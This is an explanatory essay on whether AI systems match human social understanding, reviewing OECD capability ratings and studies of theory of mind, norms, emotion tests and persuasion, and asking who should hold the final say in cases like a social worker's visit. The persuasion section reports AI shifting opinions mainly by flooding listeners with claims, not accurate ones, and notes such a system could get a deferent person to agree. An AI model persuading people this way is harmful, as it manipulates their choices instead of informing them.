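# When AI Will Match Human Social Understanding, and Who Should Decide Until Then

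## What human-level social understanding and the final say mean

Social understanding is the ability to work out what people believe, want, feel and expect, and to respond fittingly. Teachers, nurses, judges and social workers rely on it, and many of them say it is why a person, not an artificial intelligence (AI) system, should make the final decision about a pupil, a patient or a client. They mostly have in mind large language models (LLMs), like the one behind ChatGPT. Developers train these models to predict text, and usually train them further to follow instructions and reason. Whether the professionals are right depends on what it would take for such a system to match people's social understanding, and on what a person retains by making the final decision.

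Suppose a social worker visits a mother at home and asks whether she will join a parenting programme. The mother looks at the floor and does not answer. The form has a box marked "declined", and the social worker has to decide whether to tick it.

If the mother is an Aboriginal Australian, research on police interviews and courtrooms gives some reason not to assume that her silence is a refusal. In *Judicial understandings of Aboriginality and language use*, Diana Eades describes how listeners may misunderstand Aboriginal witnesses' pauses and their "gratuitous concurrence", which means agreeing with a question whatever one thinks of it. The Australian Human Rights Commission explains this habit as a way of placating the questioner, and adds that "I don't know" can express disapproval of the style of questioning. A "yes" from the mother might therefore not have been consent either. This research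 doesn't settle what this particular mother means, and she may well be refusing.

### Five abilities that "context" lumps together

Getting the silence right takes several abilities, and a person or a machine can have some of them without the others.

One is theory of mind, the psychologists' term for the ability to infer other people's beliefs, desires and intentions, including beliefs that are false. The mother may wrongly think that joining the programme would count as an admission of neglect. A social worker who doesn't realise she believes this is likely to misread what she does next.

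A social norm is a group's shared judgment about which behaviour is appropriate in a given situation, such as whether a stranger may ask directly about family matters at a first meeting. Someone can know the norm without knowing what a particular person in that situation is thinking.

Understanding a culture takes more than knowing a list of norms. Cultural context covers the norms, meanings and history of a particular group that change how an act or remark should be read. It is easy to miss when the two sides seem to share a language. In *Understanding Aboriginal silence in legal contexts*, Eades describes speakers whose dialects are quite similar but whose worldviews and ways of using the language differ, and she warns that failing to notice such differences can have serious consequences.

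Social understanding also includes social perception, which means reading gaze, tone, gesture and timing from live or recorded behaviour. Examples are noticing whether a pause lasted two seconds or twelve, and whether a mother glanced at the door or at her partner. A written case note usually leaves out these details, and someone working from the note alone cannot perceive them.

The last part is acting well over a long relationship. The best response to the silence may be to talk about something else and come back next week, which requires remembering the visit, keeping the mother's trust and noticing if her silences change.

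The difference between knowing a culture and understanding a person has already caused trouble in court. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Witnesses*, guidance for judges in New South Wales, refers them to information on how some Aboriginal people stay silent before answering. It also warns against giving juries general directions about this, because such directions encourage a stereotyped approach to Indigenous witnesses. Any direction should address the issues in the particular case. An AI system could learn every published account of Aboriginal English and still make this mistake, by applying the general pattern to a woman who was in fact saying no.

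### The OECD's social interaction scale

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the intergovernmental body that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, has made one public attempt to grade AI on nearly all of these abilities. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, are nine five-level scales covering abilities from language to robotics. About 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists worked on them over several years, and 25 researchers then reviewed them. Level 1 covers problems AI solved long ago, while a system at level 5 would replicate every aspect of the human ability.

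The social interaction scale has seven dimensions. Embodiment, social memory and identity describe how demanding the social setting is. Social communication, affective skills (handling emotion), social perception and social problem solving are the skills that a system brings to it. For the levels above the first, the OECD gives these descriptions and example tasks:

| Level | What a system can do | Example tasks |
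|---|---|---|
| 2 | Recalls events and adapts slightly; detects emotion through tone and context | Recognising individuals; applying past experience to recurring problems |
| 3 | Interprets body language; infers intent; keeps a consistent but evolving personality | Co-ordinating turn-taking at intersections; managing simple group dynamics |
| 4 | Handles ambiguity; grasps motives, group roles and the intensity of emotions | Attracting a waiter's attention; noticing that a student has disengaged; deciding when to interrupt a group |
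| 5 | Fits into any social environment, with unlimited adaptive memory and deep emotional understanding | Describing a scene from another's perspective; learning new social norms; gauging social openness from a distance |

The mother's silence probably belongs around level 4, which introduces ambiguity and motive, but the boundaries between levels aren't sharp. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* examines how teachers adapt lessons to different pupils and places building rapport, handling ambiguity and responding to emotional cues at level 5, though it calls these judgements tentative.

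The experts placed GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, at level 2. They credited it with strong social memory but marked it down because it has no body, no sense of identity and limited social perception. Sony's robot dog, AIBO, is also at level 2, for nearly opposite reasons. It has a body, basic perception and a basic identity, but it is much weaker than an LLM at social problem solving. Since such different systems share a level, the level isn't much help in judging whether either could interpret the silence.

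The rule for placing a system helps explain how this happens. According to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, a system must "consistently and reliably" possess most aspects of a level, but not necessarily all. GPT-4o could therefore reach level 2 even though it cannot make the simple movements expressing emotion that begin that level's description.

The verdict depends partly on whether a system has a body. An LLM that inferred beliefs and feelings from written accounts as well as any psychologist would still fall short of the OECD's full human level, which involves "extended, embodied interaction over time" with other embodied individuals. No improvement in reasoning about people would close that gap. The requirement seems at least partly fair for a home visit, where the social worker's posture, timing and willingness to sit quietly are part of what she does. It seems irrelevant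 to a panel that decides an appeal on the papers, because that work doesn't require gestures. Perception doesn't require a robot body either, since a camera and a microphone could pick up the mother's glance.

Identity raises a similar difficulty. It matters a great deal to a family that their caseworker stays the same recognisable person from month to month, but this hardly matters when the task is a one-off reading of a transcript. Two observers could therefore agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it has reached the human level, if they have different tasks in mind.

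The OECD's separate scale for problem solving arguably draws a more useful distinction here, between handling a social problem and noticing one. At level 3, a system handles social and ethical problems that somebody has directly described to it, which can include theory-of-mind reasoning. At level 4, it interprets a complex social environment, identifies problems for itself, and builds rapport. At level 5, which the OECD calls aspirational, it forms long-term relationships and detects things like bullying. A test question such as "a client falls silent when asked about the programme; what might she be thinking?" points out the silence, which the social worker had to notice and recognise as a problem herself.

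### How firm the rating is, and how old

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* lists social interaction among the areas that lack formal assessments, so expert judgement has to fill the gaps. The OECD concedes elsewhere that many researchers may disagree with its ratings. Impressions of how well a chatbot gets on with people can't replace formal assessments because, as the scale's developers point out, people tend to believe that AI systems are being socially responsive even when they are not.

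The commentary on the scale also seems inconsistent. It credits GPT-4o with strong social memory, but a few lines later describes AI's social memory as limited, "leading to disjointed conversations". Perhaps the first remark is about recall within a conversation and the second about continuity over months; the authors don't explain. They also state flatly that AI "lacks theory of mind", while the language scale places LLMs at a level described as including some forms of social reasoning. The chapter gives no test result to support the claim about theory of mind, so it is better to treat it as the judgement of a group of experts at a particular time.

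That time was November 2024. The ratings leave out models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which developers trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The OECD post *From PISA to AI* promised ratings of these "reasoning models" in the next edition and an update to the scales in early 2026. Its summary that AI "is still well behind humans across all scales" also describes AI as of November 2024.

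There seems to be no newer edition. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which drew comments in February 2026, still describes the indicators as a beta version and makes keeping them up to date a priority for the year. A later OECD technical report sets out the methodology and adds a draft indicator of consciousness. By June 2026 the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no second set of ratings. It did list a new measure of occupations, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which puts AI furthest from jobs that need contextual judgement and interpersonal understanding. The "Level 2" rating therefore describes systems that are now almost two years old. The scale is useful for its account of what the upper levels would require, but the rating is much less useful as a guide to where AI stands today.

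### Human-level compared with whom

If level 5 means equivalence with humans, the standard depends on which humans AI is compared with. The OECD acknowledges that some of its scales use average performance and others use experts, and it lists this inconsistency among the things to fix. It also cites a more extreme definition from Google DeepMind, which requires superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work) to outperform 100% of humans.

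Parity means that an AI performs as well as a stated group of humans on a stated ability. For decisions like the social worker's, the natural comparisons are with the average adult, the median professional, the best professional and a member of the culture concerned.

The date when AI matches humans depends on which humans it is compared with. In a hypothetical test of interpreting silences in recorded interviews, the average adult scores 60 out of 100, the median social worker 70 and the best social worker 85. An AI system that scores 55 today and gains 5 points a year would match the average adult after one year, the median social worker after three and the best after six. The wait between two parity dates is the difference between the two groups' scores divided by the yearly rate of progress, so slower progress spreads the dates further apart. An announcement after one year that "AI has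 matched humans at reading silence" could be true of the average adult without being true of the social workers whose jobs are at issue.

Membership of a culture doesn't fit on that ladder. If the interviews are with speakers of Aboriginal English, an untrained member of the community might score 95, well above the best social worker from outside it, and at the same pace the AI system would need eight years to match that. On questions of norms, the members' shared judgment also determines the right answer, because what counts as rude in a community is what people there find rude. An AI system can agree with them as closely as they agree with one another, but it is hard to see how it could know better than all of them. Shared judgment doesn't settle questions about mental states, though. The mother has her own knowledge of what her silence meant, and if she explains it later she can correct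 her neighbours as well as the social worker.

The group of people an AI system is compared with should depend on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants to know whether the system would do worse than the person now deciding should compare it with that person, who is more likely to be a median professional with a full caseload than the best in the country. A community that outsiders have long misread may reasonably insist that its own members be the standard. The two can accept all the same test scores and still give different dates for parity.

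### Four degrees of authority

The final say is the authority to make a decision binding, including the power to reject what an AI system recommends. An AI system can have a large part in a decision without having that authority. In the social worker's case its part could take any of these forms:

1. AI informs. It transcribes the visit, marks the length of the pause and brings up guidance on silence. The social worker draws her own conclusion.
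2. AI recommends. It proposes leaving the box blank and returning with an Aboriginal colleague, and nothing happens until the social worker accepts or rejects the proposal.
3. AI decides subject to veto. It records a refusal and closes the referral, unless the social worker overrules it within, say, two days.
4. AI decides alone. The refusal takes effect and no one has the power to stop it.

The important step is when an AI system goes from recommending decisions to making them subject to a professional's veto. If she is distracted or overworked, her inattention then lets the system's decision stand, where before it would only have caused delay. Both arrangements involve human review, in which a person checks an AI system's output before or after it takes effect, and both formally give the professional the final say. She may not always use it, because people are prone to automation bias,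 the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

Social workers already use AI to inform their decisions. Eichler (2026) reports in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and data, interviewed 39 social workers across 17 councils about AI transcription tools. Their views varied widely on how accurate the tools are and who is responsible for oversight. *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (Information for Practice, 2026) reports that social workers bear full responsibility for the results despite a lack of training and guidance. The institute also warned of a "great risk" of inaccurate information entering care records. Even a tool that only informs can shape a decision. If the transcript keeps the question and the next remark but omits the mother's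 silence between them, a manager who reads it later won't know there was anything to interpret.

Practitioners seem warier of AI tools the closer their use comes to making judgements. In research by Social Work England, the profession's regulator, respondents saw potential for AI to improve case recording, but were less optimistic that it could help with decisions (48%) or identify risk and need (46%).

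Capability alone doesn't determine how much authority an AI should have. In its chapter on policy uses, the OECD distinguishes jobs where AI has all the required abilities, which would allow full automation, from jobs where it has only some and would have to work alongside people. But the chapter's list of topics to discuss with people in an occupation starts with whether society wants AI ever to do the task, followed by whether a system exists that can do it.

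### The "until then" argument

Many professionals say that AI does not yet understand social and cultural context as well as people do, and that professionals should have the final say until it does.

The claim that AI can't yet match human social understanding, and that professionals should decide until it can, is a performance-based objection to AI deciding. It no longer applies if AI does the task well enough. A principle-based objection applies however well AI does the task. There are three views of who should have the final say: professionals until AI catches up, humans however capable AI becomes, or whichever decides better, humans or AI.

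## The case that AI is near or past the human level

If AI already understands people about as well as professionals do, the "until then" argument no longer applies, or soon won't. Some researchers think the test results point that way, at least for part of what professionals mean by context. They argue that a system should be judged by what it can do, and that the best systems now do as well as most people or better on tests of norms, beliefs, emotions and persuasion. They rarely claim that a chatbot has anything like a human mind. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) warn against denying that a system has an ability merely because it works differently from a human, so long as its method is general and robust.

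### Learning about minds by predicting text

During training, an LLM gives a probability to every word that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts it to give a higher probability to the word the author actually wrote. Much of what people write is about people, and what people do depends on what they believe and want. A model that represents beliefs and intentions should therefore predict text better, even though the training procedure includes no explicit reference to them.

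*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) uses a story that shows how this could work. Tom drops his keys in a bowl and goes for a run. While he is out, Mia puts them in a drawer. Tom comes back, and a model has to complete a sentence about where he will look first. Suppose one model tracks only where the keys are and gives "bowl" a probability of 0.1, while another also tracks what Tom has seen and gives "bowl" 0.9. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right word, so it is about 2.3 for the first model and about 0.1 for the second. Over billions of sentences, training favours whatever internal arrangement lowers the penalty, and representing Tom's false belief is one way to lower it.

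Street and colleagues add that language is full of words for mental states, and that speakers constantly reveal what they think and feel in conversation. Later training may also matter. In their tests, Google's PaLM model got 59% of the theory-of-mind statements right, while Flan-PaLM, which differs only in extra training to follow instructions, got 84%.

This argument shows how a text predictor could come to represent beliefs, but not that any has done so. A model would also predict "bowl", with the same low penalty, if it had learned only that characters in such stories tend to look in the first place mentioned. To tell whether a model represents beliefs or relies on a shortcut like this, researchers have to change the stories or look inside the model.

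### Looking for shared machinery

Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the internal workings of models. They reasoned that a model with real representations of mental states would probably reuse them in pragmatic reasoning, or working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony. A model that had learned a separate trick for each kind of question would have no overlap between how it handles mental states and how it handles pragmatic reasoning.

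The researchers first tested 48 openly available models on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions. Scores on the two kinds correlated at 0.68. That alone doesn't show much, since good models tend to do well on every kind of test, but theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than general language scores did.

The researchers then borrowed a method from brain imaging. They gave 20 of the models stories that call for an inference about someone's mind and stories that don't, such as one about an out-of-date bus timetable. They then switched off the internal units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, never more than 1% of all units. Accuracy fell on both theory of mind and pragmatics, and it fell further than when they switched off the same number of units whose activity barely differed.

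The researchers call this "suggestive evidence", and a stronger claim would be hard to justify. On the scale of their statistical model, switching off the theory-of-mind units lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 compared with the intact model, but by only 0.06 compared with switching off the unresponsive units, so most of the harm seems to come from removing units of any kind. One of their six predictions also failed, because the drop in pragmatics was not reliably larger than the drop in general language ability. The units they identified using stories about what speakers intend should matter most for pragmatics, but switching them off didn't have the expected effect.

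Switching off the same units also hurt the models' ability to keep track of which objects are where, which anyone following the story of Tom's keys needs to do. The experiment makes it less likely that models learn each type of social question separately, but the overlap may come partly from object tracking. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and none was a leading commercial system.

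### Everyday norms in the United States

The most striking scores for social norms come from Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviours, such as crying, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. There were also 555 participants, all from the United States and recruited online in January 2023. Each participant rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the average rating of a scenario counted as the norm.

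The researchers gave the models a different task, prompting them to imagine a number of Americans rating the scenario and to estimate the average, using up to two decimals. They asked each model five times per scenario and averaged its answers. They tested GPT-4.5 in May 2025 and the other three that August.

The researchers measured how far a model's estimate was from the group's average in each scenario, then averaged those distances to get the model's score. They scored every participant the same way, using the participant's own ratings. Because participants could give only whole numbers, the researchers also repeated the comparison with the models' estimates rounded.

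| Model | Participants beaten | Participants beaten, rounded | Mean error | Mean error, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100% | 99.6% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The paper's abstract gives the unrounded figure for GPT-4.5 and the rounded figures for the other models, but in both versions every model came closer to the group's average than at least 96% of the participants did.

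The difference between the tasks matters more. The participants rated how appropriate they personally found each behaviour, and nobody asked them to guess what others would say. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that someone who rates appropriateness is mostly reporting a shared standard, so each rating is in effect an estimate of the consensus. That seems partly right, since a person who gives belching at a job interview a 0 is not just expressing a personal taste. But people disagree about flirting on a bus, and those who know they are unusually strict would presumably guess a higher average than their own rating. The researchers suggest a future study in which people and models both predict the average.

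### Five raters and an average

A small invented example shows how much the difference can matter. Five people rate three scenarios, and a system guesses the average for each.

| | Phoning on a bus | Eating in class | Singing in the park | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 6 | 9 | 2.0 |
| Bill | 3 | 1 | 7 | 2.0 |
| Chloe | 5 | 8 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Dev | 7 | 4 | 6 | 1.3 |
| Eve | 8 | 6 | 9 | 2.0 |
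| Group average | 5 | 5 | 7 | |
| System's guess | 5.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

Overall, the system comes closer to the average than any of the five people. Chloe matches the average exactly on the bus and Bill does on the park, but nobody is close to it every time, because everyone has some views of their own. Averaging cancels out most of those views, so the system has to predict only what remains.

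Now suppose the task is to say what each person thinks about phoning on a bus. If the system answers 5.5 for everyone, it misses Ana, Bill, Dev and Eve by 2.5 points on average. If Chloe assumes that everyone agrees with her, she also misses them by 2.5 on average. So the system is no better than Chloe at predicting what each person thinks, even though it easily beat her at predicting the group.

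If an AI system's guess differs from the group average by *e*, and individual ratings vary around that average with variance *σ*², then its mean squared error in predicting individuals is *e*² + *σ*². A better estimate of the group average reduces *e* but not *σ*². To get the error below *σ*², the system would need information about the particular person.

The norm study is still good evidence that GPT-4.5 gained real knowledge of norms from text. A system that answered 5 to everything would have done badly, and a newcomer who wants to know what Americans think of eating in class would apparently do better to ask GPT-4.5 than to rely on the personal opinion of almost any one American. But the social worker needs to know what a particular mother meant by her silence, and the guidance for New South Wales judges warns against applying general knowledge about a group too readily.

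People rated the appropriateness of reading in church 6.4 on average, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7, perhaps because it interpreted the phrase as reading a novel while people thought of hymns and scripture. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema two to three points too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that mumbling sounds bad in general but is the considerate way to talk during a film. Across all 555 scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60, so an agency that used one AI system to check another's judgement of what is appropriate would get a less independent second opinion than it might expect.

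The study covers only the United States. Strimling and colleagues say models may do worse on the norms of culturally distant societies. Other researchers have since compared models with people in 90 societies.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Claims that LLMs have a human level of theory of mind go back to 2023, and most of the early ones are now out of date. According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), one well-known study found that GPT-4 solved 75% of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes two later comparisons with conflicting results. In one, GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony. In the other, it scored about 10 percentage points below people on every task. Small changes to the stories could also make the models fail, which is a large part of the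 case against human-level ability.

Street and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, tested a harder skill called higher-order theory of mind, which means reasoning about what one person thinks another person thinks, and so on. They count the reader's own state of mind as the first order, so "I think that you believe that she knows" is third-order. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with true-or-false statements from the second order to the sixth. They then collected 29,259 responses from people in the UK, each of whom judged one statement. Overall, GPT-4 got 89% right, Flan-PaLM 84% and people 90%.

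The paper came out in January 2026, but the models' answers date from February 2023 to January 2024. In a preprint with the same title, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) concluded that the best models had "developed a generalised capacity for ToM". They dropped that conclusion from the published abstract, and they caution in the discussion that the scores may not carry over to real dialogue.

The human score of 90% comes from a majority vote on each statement. If 55% of the people who saw a statement judged it correctly, the researchers counted the human answer as correct. A majority vote usually scores higher than a typical voter. In the norm study, averaging made individuals look worse beside the models, but here the voting probably makes people look better, so GPT-4's near-tie may be more impressive than it seems. The other headline result, that GPT-4 beat people at the sixth order by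 93% to 82%, is weaker than it looks, because there were only 14 statements at each order and the researchers' own test found no significant difference between the two scores.

A newer study, *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026), questions whether the statements required such deep reasoning. It gives the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?", which names four layers of belief. But if all four people watched someone move the cake, and saw one another watching, the answer is where the cake actually is. The study therefore counts how many different events in the story are needed to settle the successive layers (what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on). It calls this number the effective order, which is one in the cake example.

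They used an AI system to work out the effective order of the statements in Street and colleagues' test. Their count leaves out the reader, so it should be at least one lower than the official order, but the gap was much larger.

| Official order | GPT-4 correct | Human majority correct | Average effective order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 96% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 95% | 93% | 1.07 |
| 4 | 73% | 82% | 1.50 |
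| 5 | 82% | 98% | 1.50 |
| 6 | 93% | 82% | 2.00 |

Some of the stories say outright what one character thinks about another's thoughts, so a single sentence settles several layers. So GPT-4's 93% at the sixth order seems to show that it could handle about two distinct layers, and the people who took the test didn't show much more.

You and colleagues then wrote stories in which every layer depends on a different event, and gave them to GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the models had to answer directly, their average accuracy fell from 73.5% on questions with one layer to 20.0% on questions with four. GPT-6 Sol did best, but still fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. People also did badly, answering 33.3% of questions correctly overall and about 9% of those with four or five layers. This was a small pilot with three stories, and participants couldn't look back at a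 story while answering, so the comparison is unfair to them.

The models did much better when they could reason at length before answering, averaging 60.5% with four layers and 57.9% with five. This is a change from earlier reasoning models. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 got 98.8% of first-order questions right but only 19.6% of fourth-order ones, while V3, a related model that doesn't reason at length, got 60.8% of the fourth-order questions right.

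These results weaken the original claim of adult-level performance, because the test was easier than its labels suggested, but they don't show that people do better than the models. People may also be bad at tracking four layers of belief, and may rarely need to. A social worker is much more likely to need two layers, such as what the mother thinks the social worker believes about her. On two-layer questions, the 2026 models averaged 62% even when the prompt asked them to reason step by step. It is hard to say whether that is below the human level without scores from people who could reread the stories.

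### Emotional intelligence tests

The gap in AI's favour is wider on tests of emotional intelligence. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, against 56% for people. The models were DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Copilot 365, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two versions of ChatGPT (4 and o1). The researchers also had ChatGPT-4 write new questions for the tests, and tried these out on 467 people alongside the originals. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar advantage in choosing how to respond to social situations.

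The 56% human average comes from the studies that originally validated the tests. Schlegel and colleagues did not test people and models side by side, so some of the 25-point gap could reflect who those earlier participants were and how hard they tried, though this seems unlikely to explain all of it. The models also benefit from the averaging effect to the extent that experts or a majority determine the right answers, because models are good at predicting what a group would endorse.

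More fundamentally, tests of this kind usually describe an emotional situation and offer a choice of answers, so they don't require the test-taker to notice a problem unprompted, as the OECD's fourth level of problem solving does. All six models are also old. Giving the same tests to current models and to people, under the same conditions, would make this part of the case much stronger.

### Persuading people

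A conversation has no list of answers to choose from, and another person decides whether an attempt at persuasion has worked. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first posted in June 2026) compares AI with people who persuade competitively or professionally. The team, from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

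In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both from 2026, and older models such as ChatGPT-4o. The researchers compared each effect with that of chatting with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

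AI shifted opinions more than three groups of people did. Ordinary members of the public shifted them by 4.7 points, 8.2 fewer than AI. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm shifted them by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than AI. Fifty-six elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points, 4.6 fewer than AI, after choosing the issues and doing about eight hours of paid preparation.

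The researchers then invited the debaters back and coached them for about eight hours. The 43 who returned could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They reached 9.7 points, still 4.1 points behind the AI they competed against.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for that charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

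Of the participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. In the donation experiment, people also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. These results could mean that the AI understood its listeners better, but they don't prove it.

But the researchers trace the AI's advantage mainly to the amount of information it supplied, and supplying more information doesn't require a close reading of the listener. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters vanished (0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval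 from −1.7 to +1.6). Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

Under the same restriction, participants rated their sense of being understood by their partner 6.8 points lower on a 100-point scale. The restriction changed only how much the models wrote and how fast. Feeling understood seems to depend partly on receiving a long, quick reply, so it is a poor measure of whether the partner understood.

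The tie is arguably better evidence than the victory that AI is near the human level. Without its advantage in volume, the AI still did as well as coached debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These systems appear to be as good as some of the best people in the world at answering a stranger's objections in writing, in about 50 words. That skill could involve a good deal of working out what the other person believes. It could also come from knowing which arguments usually work, which would be another case of predicting the group.

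When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. The human persuaders were also strangers who worked only in text. The researchers point out that people whom the listener already knows and trusts may do better. A caseworker who has visited a family for months may be such a person.

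Persuasion also has a different aim from the social worker's. The experiments count a conversation as a success if the other person agrees more afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that their participants weren't just being polite, because some of the effect lasted for months. But the mother on the home visit might agree just to be polite. If she tends to agree with whoever is asking, a persuasive system could easily get her to say yes to the parenting programme, but the social worker still wouldn't know whether she wanted to join.

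## The case that AI is still far from the human level

A high test score can be misleading. Sceptics suspect that AI systems can do well on many tests by recognising familiar patterns. They add that most tests replace live behaviour with a written description, and that few require a system to act on what it has inferred. Someone can accept that GPT-4.5 estimates American norms more accurately than individual Americans' own ratings do, and still think AI is far from understanding people as a good social worker does.

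### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

Psychologists often test children's grasp of false belief with a container that holds something unexpected. In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave LLMs a written version. A bag is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. To say what Sam believes, the test-taker has to set aside what it knows about the contents. When GPT-3.5 had to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave the right answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%. Kosinski concluded that such models did about as well as nine-year-olds.

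Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered a test in which Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate." When the bag was transparent and Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still assigned a 95% probability to her believing it held chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. Asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 assigned the basket a 99% probability. The model seems to have learned that characters in such stories are wrong about where things are.

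When the story of the transparent bag continued "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", GPT-3.5 still preferred the correct answer, "popcorn", by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported a failure here too, but that result depended on an accidental double space in the prompt. This sensitivity counts against the model, because a typing slip shouldn't change anyone's view of what Sam believes. But it also makes a single failure weaker evidence than it looks.

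Ullman thinks a few failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a machine gets 100 times-table questions right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the tables, and nobody would say it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply.

One reply is that the step models miss may have little to do with understanding minds. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container stories bit by bit and found that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that stating this outright removes many of the errors. So the models may have reasoned properly about belief but known too little about transparent containers. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody on a home visit will spell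 out what the mother could see and hear.

### An uneven profile

Much newer models still struggled to work out what other people can see. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) adapted 46 kinds of psychological task into 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, and tested 22 models on them, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max. Human annotators settled the answers, so a model's score also measures how often it agreed with them.

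The best models scored above 80% overall. On emotions, desires and non-literal speech, most scores were between 80% and 95%. But on perception, which includes working out what someone sees from where they are standing, the median model scored about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

Scores varied widely even within one category. Models averaged about 95% on questions about people with several desires, but about 60% on the "yummy-yucky" task, which tests whether one can recognise that another person likes a food one dislikes. It would be very unusual for an adult to understand sarcasm well but do worse than chance at judging what someone else could see. Such uneven scores make it risky to infer one of a model's social abilities from another, as people reasonably do with each other.

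The models were at a disadvantage because they had to answer with a letter without reasoning first. Reasoning at length helped the models a great deal in You and colleagues' study, so it might raise the perception score too. The median also includes several small models from 2023 and 2024.

### How people do on the same stories

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CoMMET*, offer a more favourable comparison for AI. They built 591 new stories from a booklet that psychologists use with children. Models answered in their own words, and a story counted as correct only if every answer about it was right. In one type of story, a child asks Grandpa for the big apple, but leaves hide the biggest one from him, so he picks the medium one. On the 399 stories that a reader could solve from the text alone, the results were:

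| | All stories, text only | All stories, with pictures | Perception, text only | Perception, with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 81% | 88% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93% | 92% | 86% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 88% | 100% | 95% |

People did worst on stories with crossed misunderstandings. In one, Leo asks for a race car and then changes his mind, but his mother doesn't hear him. People got 25% of these stories right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 57% from text and 29% with pictures.

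If adults get about a fifth of these stories wrong, a wrong answer can't by itself show that someone lacks theory of mind, which weakens the argument from isolated failures. Ullman could reply that the kind of error matters, since a tired reader who loses track of Leo's toys makes a different mistake from a model that doesn't account for a bag being transparent.

Several of the category scores are exact multiples of one-eighth, so the human sample was probably small. Google's Gemini models also wrote the stories and marked the answers, although people checked every story.

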